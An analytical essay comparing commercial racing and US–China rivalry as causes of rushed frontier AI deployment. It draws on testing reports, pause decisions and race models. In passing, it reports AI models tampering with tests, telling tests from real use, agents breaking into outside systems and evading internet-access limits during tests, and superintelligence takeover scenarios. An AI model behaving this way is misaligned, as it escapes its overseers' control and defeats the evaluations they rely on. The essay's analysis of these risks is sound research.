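# Commercial Racing and Interstate Rivalry as Causes of Unsafe Frontier AI Deployment

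## The question and the two kinds of race

A frontier developer is an organisation that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. The best known are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States and DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba in China. They mostly build general-purpose models, which the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes as systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks, such as writing text and computer code. These companies compete for customers, investors and prestige, while the states that host them compete for military and political power. Either contest can push a developer to deploy a model before anyone knows whether it is safe, and people who worry about this disagree over which contributes more to the danger. One way to examine the disagreement is to ask how much of the danger would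 go away if the states stopped competing while the companies continued.

The danger is misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers or users did not intend, something it can do without being malicious or conscious. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) explains how this can happen. Developers train a model partly by rewarding it for good results. The reward is only a stand-in for what they want, so a capable model may find an unintended way to collect it. A model rewarded for making software pass its tests, for example, might learn to tamper with the tests. A second problem is harder to spot, because developers can see what a model does in training but not why, and many different goals could produce the same good behaviour. The model may then behave quite differently in an unfamiliar situation.

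It remains unclear how likely severe misalignment is. Rendall and colleagues cite Rose Hadshar, who reviewed the evidence in 2023 and found it hard to be very confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large threat to human survival or that it poses none. Developers test their models before release partly to find out, but the tests have become less trustworthy. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed. Harder tests presumably take longer, and developers in a race are short of time.

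A faulty model kept in a laboratory does little harm. It becomes dangerous as people give it users, tools and authority. When a model has many users, one fault can appear in many places at once, and Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems each week. Tools let a model act as well as talk, for example by running code or logging in to other computers. Rendall and colleagues cite a case from the summer of 2026 in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents were taking a test at the time, not serving customers, and both OpenAI and the evaluation organisation METR published reports on the case. A model gains authority when people act on its judgement without checking it, or let it decide alone. Rendall and colleagues worry that in a crisis between nuclear powers, leaders short of time might rely on an AI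 system whose blind spots they do not know.

Deployment means any real use of a model, whether by the public, the company that built it or a government. Developers often use a model in their own work, which is called internal deployment, before releasing it to the public, and sometimes they never release it. Classified use, on a government's secret networks, is closed to the public and most outside evaluators. Some deployments are also very hard to undo. If a developer publishes a model's trained parameters, making it an open-weight model, anyone can run or alter it and the developer cannot recall it.

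### Who competes, for what, and what losing costs

Commercial racing is competition among companies for customers, capital, staff or a technical lead, in which companies gain by moving before their rivals. A company that loses may forfeit revenue, its best researchers and its next round of funding. At worst it fails, or a rival buys it. Its owners suffer, but its employees can find other jobs and its customers can buy from the winner. How hard a company races should depend on the contest prize, which is the reward that only the leader gets, excluding the value that every surviving competitor keeps. The contest prize is small if five companies can all profit well from selling useful models, and enormous if the leader takes nearly the whole market.

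Interstate rivalry is competition between states for security and power, and it ranges from peacetime tension to war. The losing state may have to submit to a stronger one, and its leaders may fear for its survival. Rendall and colleagues note that some people expect the first country to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) to be able to dominate the world. This expectation can do damage even if it is wrong. Karl Mueller, in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), stresses that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology, whatever its true state. Formal models of races capture part of the difference between companies and states with a number called enmity, which ranges from 0, when a rival's safe success does a competitor no harm, to 1, when it is as bad for the competitor as a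 disaster.

In both races, a developer that rushes gets the whole benefit of its speed but bears only part of the danger, since most of the people a disaster would hurt work elsewhere. The danger that falls on others, which the developer therefore ignores, is a hazard externality. The familiar remedy for companies, at least in principle, is for a government to impose a limit on speed or a safety duty on every competitor at once, so that none falls behind by being careful. A government cannot impose such a rule on a rival power. The rival has to agree to it, and each side then has to find out whether the other is cheating.

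### One name for two contests

Much writing on "the AI race" still treats the two races as one. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries to rate 24 risks from AI. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The study ran for three rounds between September and November 2025. One of the risks was "competitive dynamics", defined for the experts as competition in which "AI developers or state-like actors" rush out AI systems "to maximize strategic or economic advantage", making unsafe releases more likely. This definition groups developers with states, and strategic advantage with economic advantage.

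The experts rated the severity of this risk over five years at 3.49 on a scale from 1 to 5, which put it at the top of the list, level with dangerous AI capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks. If companies and governments added no new safeguards, they gave it a 16.6% chance of ending in catastrophe by 2030, meaning something like a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. With "pragmatic" safeguards, the estimate fell to 7%, one of the largest drops for any risk.

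These numbers are averages of opinion, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge their weaknesses. Specialists in a risk tend to rate extreme outcomes as more likely than experienced forecasters do, people who volunteer for such surveys may worry more than their peers, and 79% of the sample came from Europe or North America. Even a perfectly calibrated panel would have left the main question open, because nobody asked the experts how much of the 16.6% came from companies and how much from states. The fall to 7% with safeguards doesn't separate the two either. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description of the safeguards short, and they acknowledge that different experts may have imagined different policies. One might have pictured a licensing law, another an agreement between Washington and Beijing. The experts also rated misalignment as a separate risk (9% even with safeguards), so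 the figure for competition does not measure how much misalignment competition causes.

Writers on security have a similar problem. Kreps and colleagues use no single definition of a race, as the editors of their collection point out. The editors also mention an article in which Colin Kahl and Jim Mitre count five separate races between the United States and China alone. By "stability" the contributors generally mean the absence of conflict between states, not the safety of the AI systems themselves. A fast race could conceivably be good for one and bad for the other. Sarah Kreps argues that a faster and more open race might lower the risk of war by shortening the period in which rivals guess at each other's abilities. Even if she is right, a faster race would not give developers more time for testing.

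Company leaders also blur the distinction between the two kinds of race. Rendall and colleagues quote Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, on the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". It is hard to separate Meta's interest from the country's in that phrase.

### Peace, and four possible worlds

In this comparison, peace means a lasting fall in the military threat that states see in one another. It does not imply a treaty on AI, and states can also have arms treaties without peace. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit nuclear missiles in 1972 while each kept thousands of warheads for use against the other. Nor does peace stop companies from competing. Boeing and Airbus compete although their home governments are military allies. Peace might well make an AI treaty easier to sign, but the treaty would be a further step, and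 counting its benefits as benefits of peace would more or less settle the question by definition.

With companies either racing or restrained, and states either hostile or at peace, there are four worlds to compare.

| | States hostile | States at peace |
|---|---|---|
| Companies racing | Double race: developers feel pressure from rival firms and from governments that fear a rival power | Company race: firms still compete for customers and capital, but governments see no military threat in a foreign lead |
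| Companies restrained | State race: a common rule holds firms back, while governments still want the strongest models for their own security | No race: neither firms nor governments gain much from skipping a test |

The world of late 2026 is in the double race, with the states hostile but not at war. Some would place it closer to the company race than one would think from the headlines. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, and they take looser American controls on chip exports as a sign that the United States has not raced consistently either.

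Peace between the states reduces the risk by the difference between the risk in the double race and the risk in the company race. The size of that difference depends on how the two pressures combine. If they add up, peace removes the states' share of the risk and leaves the companies' share. If either pressure is enough to make developers skip their tests, peace alone changes very little, and so does regulating companies alone, because the other pressure remains. A more hopeful possibility is that each pressure helps sustain the other. In that case, companies would lose one of their best arguments against regulation once the foreign threat faded, and the remaining company race might gradually end too.

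The main positions differ over how the two kinds of race contribute to unsafe deployment. Those who see interstate rivalry as the deeper cause, including Rendall and colleagues, stress that regulation can sometimes stop a race to the bottom within a country but is much less able to stop one between countries. Others hold that competition between companies is enough by itself to cause unsafe deployment. They can cite Miles Brundage's observation, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, that companies are already visibly cutting corners on safety. A third view is that each race sustains the other. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, thinks the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence comes almost entirely from "US-associated actors", and much of the lobbying comes from the technology industry.

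A separate dispute is whether state control would be safer than company control. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that a healthy American lead would give the country room to slow down for safety when it mattered. Rendall and colleagues answer that a monopoly on superintelligence could also create dictators at home, and that a government in the lead might not care much about alignment. The second objection seems more immediate, since a lead improves safety only if whoever holds it chooses to use it for that purpose.

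### The American lead in late 2026

At the end of November 2026, the best public American model led the best Chinese one by 18 points on the Intelligence Index, a combined score that the testing firm Artificial Analysis compiles from many benchmarks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47, with OpenAI, Google and Meta in between. Other leading Chinese developers include Zhipu, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Xiaomi. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three American champions with a changing group of dozens in China.

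A gap in points is hard to convert into time, so a more useful measure is how long ago American developers reached the level that Chinese developers have reached now. Tom's Hardware reports that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that Zhipu's GLM 5.3 is six to seven months behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The article adds that the gap could grow to nine months as the United States tightens access to chips and American companies make it harder to train new models on the output of theirs. Older measurements are fairly similar. Epoch AI found an average lag of seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14 months. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind.

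Other measures make the gap look tiny. In October 2026 analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 3%, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*, because DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 on the LiveBench benchmark and Anthropic's model scored 83.4. Both findings can be true, because when two models answer most of a test's questions correctly, a small difference in score can hide a larger difference on harder work. Rankings also change quickly. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro, on its release in October, ranked above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the Intelligence Index. Within weeks American developers had released stronger models and Artificial Analysis had changed its method. Six or seven months is the best single estimate of the gap for now, but it could easily be out of date by spring.

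The figure matters for pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capability so that safety work can keep up. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for pacing in September 2026 but wrote that in democracies it "will be limited by the lead that US companies have over authoritarian regimes". Taken literally, that limits American developers to a delay of about half a year. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough. They wanted a longer lead before slowing down, but none of them had a clear answer.

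## How competition among companies has affected safety testing

OpenAI tested GPT-4 for six months before releasing it in March 2023, so a company with a lead of six or seven months over its competitors could then have finished safety testing before they caught up. By April 2025, some of the people testing OpenAI's newest models had less than a week to do so.

Competition can shorten safety testing. When a rival releases a strong model, or seems about to, executives may move their own launch forward or refuse to delay it. Training still takes the same amount of time, so the company cuts weeks from testing, much of which requires a finished model. Testers then drop the slowest tests or start on an unfinished version, and the people who approve the launch decide without some of the results.

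Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who were all working at OpenAI at the time, described the incentive to cut back on safety work in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). Safety work takes money and time, and the delay matters more if the first company to market gains an advantage. That company may sign up customers who find it a nuisance to switch, or get scarce chips, data and researchers before its rivals do. Askell and colleagues noted that the pressure to hurry might be weak, because a company that arrives second can copy the leader's research and learn what customers want, and in some industries latecomers do better. They also pointed out that AI companies may compete indefinitely to stay ahead. In that case, the temptation to skip tests comes back with every new model.

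### GPT-4o and the fixed launch date

One of the best-documented cases is GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched on 13 May 2024. It was the company's first big chance to apply its new Preparedness Framework, a set of rules for measuring catastrophic risks before a launch. According to a Washington Post investigation carried by the Sun Journal, OpenAI's leaders set a launch date in May, and testers squeezed the evaluations into a single week despite complaints from employees. OpenAI invited its staff to a launch party before the testing had begun. One of three people who spoke to the Post anonymously said, "We basically failed at the process."

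OpenAI partly disagreed. A spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said the company "didn't cut corners" but recognised that the launch had been stressful. A member of the preparedness team said a week had been enough to finish the tests, but admitted that the timing was "squeezed" and that the company was rethinking its approach. The team had practised for the tests in the weeks before and lined up human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It had also warned the Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the results and advises OpenAI's leaders, that there would be little time to read them.

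The team also had a fallback plan. In April it agreed with senior executives that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. This was a real safeguard, but it meant that OpenAI planned to go ahead with a launch even if the test results were bad.

OpenAI's testing of GPT-4o lasted longer than the famous week. Its *GPT-4o System Card* describes work by more than 100 outside "red teamers", people who deliberately try to make a model misbehave, on successive versions from early March to late June 2024, so some of them were still looking for faults six weeks after the launch. OpenAI seems to have tested the model for months but rushed the formal tests for catastrophic risk, which were meant to decide whether it could launch. Employees had expected the model to pass, and many were upset mainly because the company had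 treated its new rules as an afterthought.

The role of rivals is less clear. No one quoted in the Sun Journal blamed a particular competitor. The launch came one day before Google opened its annual developer conference, so competition may have influenced the timing, but a company can also set an unreasonable deadline without pressure from rivals. William Saunders, a research engineer who had left OpenAI in February, said he had already noticed a pattern of rushing safety work to meet a shipping date.

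### From months to days

The evidence about competitors is more direct for 2025. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) describes an April report in the Financial Times, based on eight people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had cut its testing time from months to days. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* says testers had six months for GPT-4 but only days for o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes one tester who called this reckless because more powerful models require more caution. The Financial Times's sources said that OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. All three are American companies, so they would still have been in the market if the United States and China had not been rivals.

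The Decoder also reports that testers had to give up a kind of test in which they train a model further on specialised material, such as biology, to see how much more dangerous it becomes. These tests help find the worst that someone could do with a model, but they take custom data, outside experts and time. OpenAI had committed to them, but the Financial Times found that it had run them only on older and weaker models. A former employee also criticised OpenAI's habit of testing "checkpoints", intermediate versions of a model that the company changes before release.

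OpenAI replied that it had automated much of the work. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, thought the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also said that its checkpoints were nearly identical to the finished models and that nobody had set a standard for how much extra training a test should include. The last point is true, but OpenAI had made its own promises about testing.

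METR, the evaluation organisation, had a similar complaint about its outside tests of o3 and a smaller model, o4-mini. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reports that METR did its evaluation "in a relatively short time" and gave the models only simple software for using tools and working in steps. METR expected that more effort would have improved the models' performance. A hurried tester is therefore much more likely to miss a dangerous ability than to find one that isn't there. METR's statement is good evidence because it was public and came from the people who ran the tests, whereas the many press stories that month all repeated the same Financial Times investigation.

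The drop from six months to a few days probably exaggerates how much testing was lost. GPT-4 was a new generation of model, while o3 came out within months of o1 and o3-mini, which were similar models, so testers already knew something about how it would behave. Automation must have saved some time too. But the people who complained knew all this and still thought they had too little time.

### Late reports and a "code red"

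Other companies were slow to publish their results. Google released an early version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 and published a safety report about three weeks later. Google said the release was experimental and that it had tested the model beforehand. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 but did not publish a safety report until August. Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to the company, said xAI had run tests for dangerous capabilities before the launch.

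Both replies could be true. A company in a hurry may finish the tests and postpone writing the report. Even so, customers were using the models for weeks before outsiders could check the companies' work, and by then a critic who found a serious gap could only ask the companies to fix it.

The clearest example of a rival's release changing a company's plans is OpenAI's response to Google's Gemini 3 at the end of 2025. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* reported in December that OpenAI had declared an internal "code red". The company postponed several other projects to concentrate on improving ChatGPT and released a new model, GPT-5.2, before the middle of the month. Fidji Simo, its head of applications, said the extra resources had helped but the code red was not the reason the model came out that week.

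A code red does not necessarily lead to shorter safety tests. A company can also speed up work on a product by moving engineers from another one, which does little harm, and OpenAI did at least some of this. The case is therefore strong evidence that a rival's release can change a company's plans, but much weaker evidence that such changes shorten testing.

### Safety promises that depend on rivals

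Most leading developers now publish a framework of rules for when to hold a model back. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025, and note that most efforts to manage AI risk remain voluntary. A typical framework commits a company to adding safeguards if a model becomes able to do something dangerous, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. Some frameworks also cover the case in which a rival does not add similar safeguards.

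OpenAI rewrote its safety framework in April 2025, a few days after the Financial Times story. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) led with the company's decision to stop treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. The new version also lets OpenAI relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed and judge that relaxing the requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly.

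Google DeepMind kept more discretion over its safeguards. Its framework of February 2025 presents them as recommendations for the whole industry, and says that Google's own adoption of them may depend on whether other companies adopt similar ones. Under this wording, Google could reconsider even if no rival had released anything dangerous. Anthropic's policy at the time was somewhere in between. If a competitor was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent protection, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, but it would then acknowledge the overall risk and make the case for regulation to the US government.

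The argument for such clauses is that a safeguard achieves little if a criminal can get the same help elsewhere. This is fairly persuasive for weapons, because a criminal needs only one unguarded model, but much less so for misalignment. If one company has released a model that may pursue its own goals, a second company that releases another untested model adds to the danger.

The clauses also allow the least careful developer to set the standard for everyone else. When DeepSeek released a model in December 2025, apparently without safety tests, Shakeel Hashim of Transformer worried that it would strengthen the case for American companies to cut corners too. They could argue that dangerous models were going to exist anyway, so they might as well release another.

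Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the company's commitment to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards for what its models could do. Semafor and Transformer reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic said that if a careful company paused alone, less careful ones would set the pace, which might make the world less safe. The policy now relies instead on published plans for safety work and regular reports on risk.

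This reasoning has some merit, because OpenAI and Google would presumably have carried on if Anthropic had stopped in February 2026. But a promise to pause only with a significant lead applies mostly when pausing would do the company little competitive harm. It doesn't apply in a close race, when the pressure to skip tests is greatest.

### The pauses of 2026

A few months later, two companies slowed down anyway. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused part of the training that prepares its latest models for release. The pause, which it announced on 18 August, lasted two weeks. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that it kept its largest planned training run of this type on hold until 28 August. Anthropic, whose models had also broken into other organisations' computers during tests, wrote on 31 August that it had halted outside evaluations of their hacking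 abilities and had paused its riskier training exercises for several weeks.

OpenAI went further in September. After an agent in training got around the limits on its internet access on the 20th, the company said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press reported that training would resume only when OpenAI was confident in additional safeguards. On 28 September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

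This was nearly the opposite of what happened with GPT-4o. The tests found a problem and OpenAI delayed the launch, even though it faced more strong competitors than it had in 2024. The delay is evidence against the view that competition makes restraint impossible.

There are some possible explanations. Both companies were reacting to break-ins that had already happened, a much stronger reason to stop than a worry that a longer test might find something. The August pauses were also short and partial. OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra to selected customers on 3 September, less than a week after it restarted its largest training run. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra was a bigger sacrifice, but OpenAI already had a very strong model on sale.

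OpenAI's rivals did not pause their releases. NDTV cites a count by Nikkei in which ten leading Chinese developers launched 16 models in September, while the large American developers launched or updated at least 10 to 12 models and variants. One of them was Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which came out two days after OpenAI's incident of 20 September. These companies must have trained most of the models well before September and would probably have released them on much the same dates even without the incident, so the releases are not evidence that they sped up to exploit OpenAI's troubles.

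By the end of November, OpenAI trailed Anthropic on the Intelligence Index. This may have been because OpenAI had been cautious, but Anthropic had paused some training too. A delay of a few weeks seems to set a leading developer back so little that the effect is hard to find in the results, though a delay of several months could have a larger effect.

### Would the tests have been short without rivals?

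Competition gives companies more reason to rush, but a company with no competitors might still test too little. Askell and colleagues point out that buyers cannot easily judge how safe a complex model is, so they won't pay much extra for a safer one. Some of the harm from an unsafe model would also fall on people outside the company, whether or not it had rivals. And a monopolist would still lose revenue for every month it held back a finished model. However, companies also have reasons to be careful, because unsafe products bring lawsuits, stricter regulation and a bad reputation, and most people who work at these companies do not want to hurt anyone.

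OpenAI's history is consistent with the view that competition shortens safety testing. The company tested GPT-4 for six months when it had a clear lead, and it tested later models faster as Google and others caught up. Askell and colleagues cite research on long-running races which finds that a leader has less reason to trade safety for speed when it is far ahead. But between 2023 and 2025 OpenAI also automated its tests, released models more often and grew into a company worth $300 billion, with investors to satisfy. Its history alone therefore can't show how much of the faster testing was due to competition.

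Research on competition among biologists comes closer to an experiment. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, studied scientists who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. These scientists earn credit largely by publishing first, and they usually don't know how far competing teams have got. Each extra month of work improves the result but also gives competitors more time to publish first. Hill and Stein predicted that the most important proteins would be studied least carefully, because those proteins attract the most competitors.

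Researchers can rarely test such a claim, because the quality of research is usually a matter of opinion. Protein structures are an exception. Scientists deposit them in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which scores each one on how detailed the data are and how well the proposed shape fits those data. Hill and Stein combined three of these scores for 20,434 newly solved structures. They measured each protein's importance by predicting how many citations it would attract, using only facts that a researcher could have known before starting. They then compared proteins at the 90th percentile of predicted citations with those at the 10th.

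| Comparison | Time taken | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Important proteins against less important ones, in ordinary laboratories | About two and a half months less (11%) | 0.7 standard deviations lower |
| The same, after subtracting the pattern among scientists who race less | More than four months less (20%) | 0.4 standard deviations lower |
| Survey: a rival is very likely, against very unlikely | 11 months instead of 17 (34% less) | Score for planned checks 3.4% lower |

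The important proteins were about 60% more likely to be the subject of a race between teams. They might also be harder to solve, which could explain the effect on quality. Adjusting for a protein's size and complexity reduced that effect by only about a tenth, but these measures could miss other difficulties.

Hill and Stein therefore turned to a group of scientists with less reason to race. Structural genomics groups receive public money to map as many kinds of protein as possible, and they publish only 19% of their structures in journals, compared with 83% for other laboratories. If important proteins were simply harder to map, the quality of these groups' work on them should have fallen just as much. It did fall, but by much less. The second row of the table shows the other laboratories' decline minus that of the structural genomics groups, which is the best estimate of the effect of racing.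 Hill and Stein regard it as a lower bound, since the structural genomics groups may race a little too.

The survey tests cause and effect more directly. The researchers asked 309 structural biologists to imagine that they had promising early results, and told them at random either that another team was almost certainly working on the same thing or that almost certainly nobody was. Those with a rival planned to finish six months sooner and to do slightly less checking. The results were similar in most of the other fields surveyed, from ecology to physics, with 8,237 responses altogether. However, people may not do what they say they would, and fewer than one in ten of the scientists contacted across these fields replied.

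Two of the findings support OpenAI's defence. The structural genomics groups finished their work on average more than a year sooner than other laboratories, largely because they seldom wrote papers, and their work on less important proteins was of about the same quality. A short project is therefore not necessarily careless, and the same could be true of automated tests. The scientists in the survey also cut their time by a third while giving up very few checks, so people in a hurry seem to protect the checks and save time elsewhere. But this must have a limit. Going from six months to a week is a far deeper cut than a third, and testers who had already trimmed everything else would have to drop tests.

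The size of the prize suggests that the effect could be worse in AI. The scientists were racing for a fairly modest one. Hill and Stein's earlier paper, *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2023), found that teams beaten to a result were only 2.6% less likely to publish. If such a small penalty is enough to lower the quality of research, a race for billions of dollars could presumably do more damage, although AI companies also have to worry about lawsuits and angry customers.

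Structural biologists can also repair their mistakes. Later teams solved many of the rushed structures again and recovered about three-quarters of the lost quality. Hill and Stein estimate that this work has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. An AI developer can often repair a model that runs on its own computers, but it cannot repair an open-weight model that thousands of people have already copied, or undo what a misaligned model did before anyone noticed.

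## How much risk states accept under military threat

When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, it gave up some revenue and perhaps some prestige. A government that was losing a war and wanted the model to plan air strikes would have had to weigh the bad test results against a possible defeat, and might well have used the model anyway. States generally have more to lose than companies, which could make them either more careful with a dangerous technology or more willing to gamble on it.

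### Relative power and the cost of waiting

States have a reason to gamble under military threat because no court limits what the winner of a war can take, as a bankruptcy court limits what creditors can take from a failed company. States therefore care about their power relative to rivals. While a company can be quite profitable in second place, a state with the second-best army may lose the war.

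Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, turn this into a formula:

security = own AI capability − ψ × rival's AI capability

The weight ψ measures how much a state worries about its rival's capability. At 0, the state doesn't care what its rival can do, and at 1, each point of capability the rival gains cancels one of the state's own. A state that pauses alone becomes less secure because its rival's capability keeps growing while its own stands still.

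The formula leaves out the chance of a disaster, but it can be added. Suppose two states each have a capability of 100. One is about to reach 110, and the other can keep up only by skipping safety tests. A disaster would reduce both states' security to 0. The table shows the highest chance of disaster that the second state should accept to keep up.

| Weight on the rival (ψ) | Security if it waits | Security if it keeps up | Highest acceptable chance of disaster |
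|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 110 | 9% |
| 0.5 | 45 | 55 | 18% |
| 0.8 | 12 | 22 | 45% |

Keeping up with the rival adds ten points in every row, but the acceptable risk rises with ψ because a state that fears its rival more has less security left to protect. Peace would lower ψ, and in this example lowering it from 0.8 to 0.5 cuts the acceptable risk by more than half.

The formula gives an implausible result if ψ reaches 1. Waiting is then worth −10, which is worse than the disaster, so the state should accept any risk. Most citizens would rather live under a stronger neighbour than die, and they value many things besides power, so the formula probably describes the thinking of a worried general staff better than the interests of a country.

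### Who pays when a gamble fails

The argument that companies take bigger risks rests on limited liability, under which shareholders can lose only what they invested. If a company worth $500 billion caused $5 trillion of damage, it would go bankrupt, and its owners would have paid for a tenth of the harm. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the economist Steven Shavell described how people who cannot pay for all the damage they might do have too little reason to prevent it. Catalini and colleagues use a similar idea in their model of companies that deploy AI agents without checking the agents' work, where hidden harm reduces a company's profit only by the amount the law or insurers charge for it.

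The hazard externality should be smaller for a state than for a company, because the dead and injured would include the state's own soldiers, taxpayers and voters. It should still be very large, since the United States has only about 4% of the world's people. Limited liability matters less as the possible disaster gets bigger, because it protects shareholders' savings but not their lives. An executive who believed that a model might kill everyone would have as much reason to stop as a president would.

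A country's leaders choose which risks to take, but its people bear the losses. A leader who expects to lose power anyway may try something desperate, which political scientists call gambling for resurrection. The phrase comes from banking. In the 1980s many American savings and loan associations were effectively bankrupt, so their owners had little left to lose. Some used government-insured deposits for wild speculation that might save their businesses. Cleaning up the industry cost taxpayers about $124 billion.

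George Downs and David Rocke applied the idea to war in *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection* (1994). In their model, citizens know less about a war than their leader does, so they judge the leader largely by the result. A leader who would lose office by accepting defeat has little more to lose by fighting on, and may continue a war that citizens would stop if they knew the facts.

In *War and Punishment* (2000), Hein Goemans argued that the risks leaders take in war depend on what would happen to them if they lost. Democratic leaders usually just lose office, and harsh dictators can often survive a moderate defeat. But leaders who exclude many people from power and cannot crush a revolt may face exile, prison or death after even a small defeat, so they have little more to lose by taking large risks to win. His main example is Germany in the First World War. In January 1917 its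 leaders decided to let submarines sink merchant ships without warning, although this would probably bring the United States into the war. The navy had calculated that sinking 600,000 tons of shipping a month would force Britain to give up within five months. The United States declared war in April, and Germany lost the following year.

The theory applies to leaders who already expect to lose, and in late 2026 neither the United States nor China is losing a major war. But it suggests that the state falling behind may take the greatest risks. Rendall and colleagues similarly argue that letting a machine decide when to launch nuclear weapons might appeal most to weaker states that are losing ground. They mention the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent.

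Psychological experiments give another reason to expect threatened states to gamble. In *Prospect Theory* (1979), Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky gave people a choice between losing 3,000 Israeli pounds for certain and an 80% chance of losing 4,000. The gamble was worse on average, but 92% chose it. When the same amounts were gains, 80% took the certain 3,000. People also tend to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain (loss aversion). Rose McDermott used these findings in *Risk-Taking in International Politics* (1998) to explain why President Carter, already in political trouble over the American hostages in Iran, approved a dangerous rescue mission in 1980 that failed and left eight American servicemen dead.

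The political scientist Jack Levy has pointed out that these explanations are hard to test because a historian has to guess what a leader regarded as normal, and therefore what would have felt like a loss. The same guess matters for AI, because an American president who sees a large lead over China as normal may feel any narrowing of it as a loss and take risks to prevent it, even while the United States is still ahead.

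### Should fear of losing control be enough?

Fear of nuclear war has helped restrain nuclear powers for 80 years, so it might seem that a sufficiently frightening AI would also restrain them. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains why it might not. The paper compares the two cases by working out how large a prize would have to be before a state acted first. For a nuclear attack, the answer is

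required prize = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

where π is the chance that the attack destroys the enemy's weapons, D is the damage if it does not, and I is the cost of acting. If the chance of success is one half and the cost of acting is negligible, the prize has to be at least as large as the damage. If the damage doubles, so does the required prize. A state that waits is fairly safe, since its enemy also fears retaliation.

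In an AI race, a state that waits may not be safe, because its rival could deploy and cause the same disaster, or succeed and dominate everyone else. Since the state risks the disaster whether it deploys or waits, the damage cancels out of the comparison, and a worse disaster does not raise the prize needed to justify deployment.

This bleak result depends on the assumptions that the rival will go ahead anyway and that the winner will dominate completely. The size of the disaster matters again if the rival might wait too, because waiting then reduces the chance of disaster. It also matters if both states build dangerous systems, because the second adds to the risk from the first.

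Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that states should be frightened enough not to race to superintelligence. People who want the United States to race believe superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, even over countries with nuclear weapons. Katzke and Futerman accept this for the sake of argument and point out that a system able to defeat the Chinese armed forces could also defeat the American ones if the United States lost control of it.

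Katzke and Futerman argue that a lead is decisive only if AI improves too fast for rivals to catch up or interfere. Such speed would also make loss of control more likely, because researchers would have little time to work out how to control the system. A race makes this worse by moving money and staff from safety work to capability. They also warn that a rival might attack the data centres before the system was finished, and that even if everything went to plan, the few people in control of a superintelligence could take over their own country.

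Since winning would be so dangerous, they conclude that the states are in a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back if the other does. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too, so holding back requires little trust.

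The result depends heavily on the payoff for racing alone. If that payoff were 9 instead of 2, a state would need to be more than 50% confident that its rival would not race, and if it were above 10, racing would be better whatever the rival did. A leader who takes all three dangers seriously might agree with Katzke and Futerman's value of 2, but one who thinks that American engineers can control the system and American courts can control its owners would choose a much higher number.

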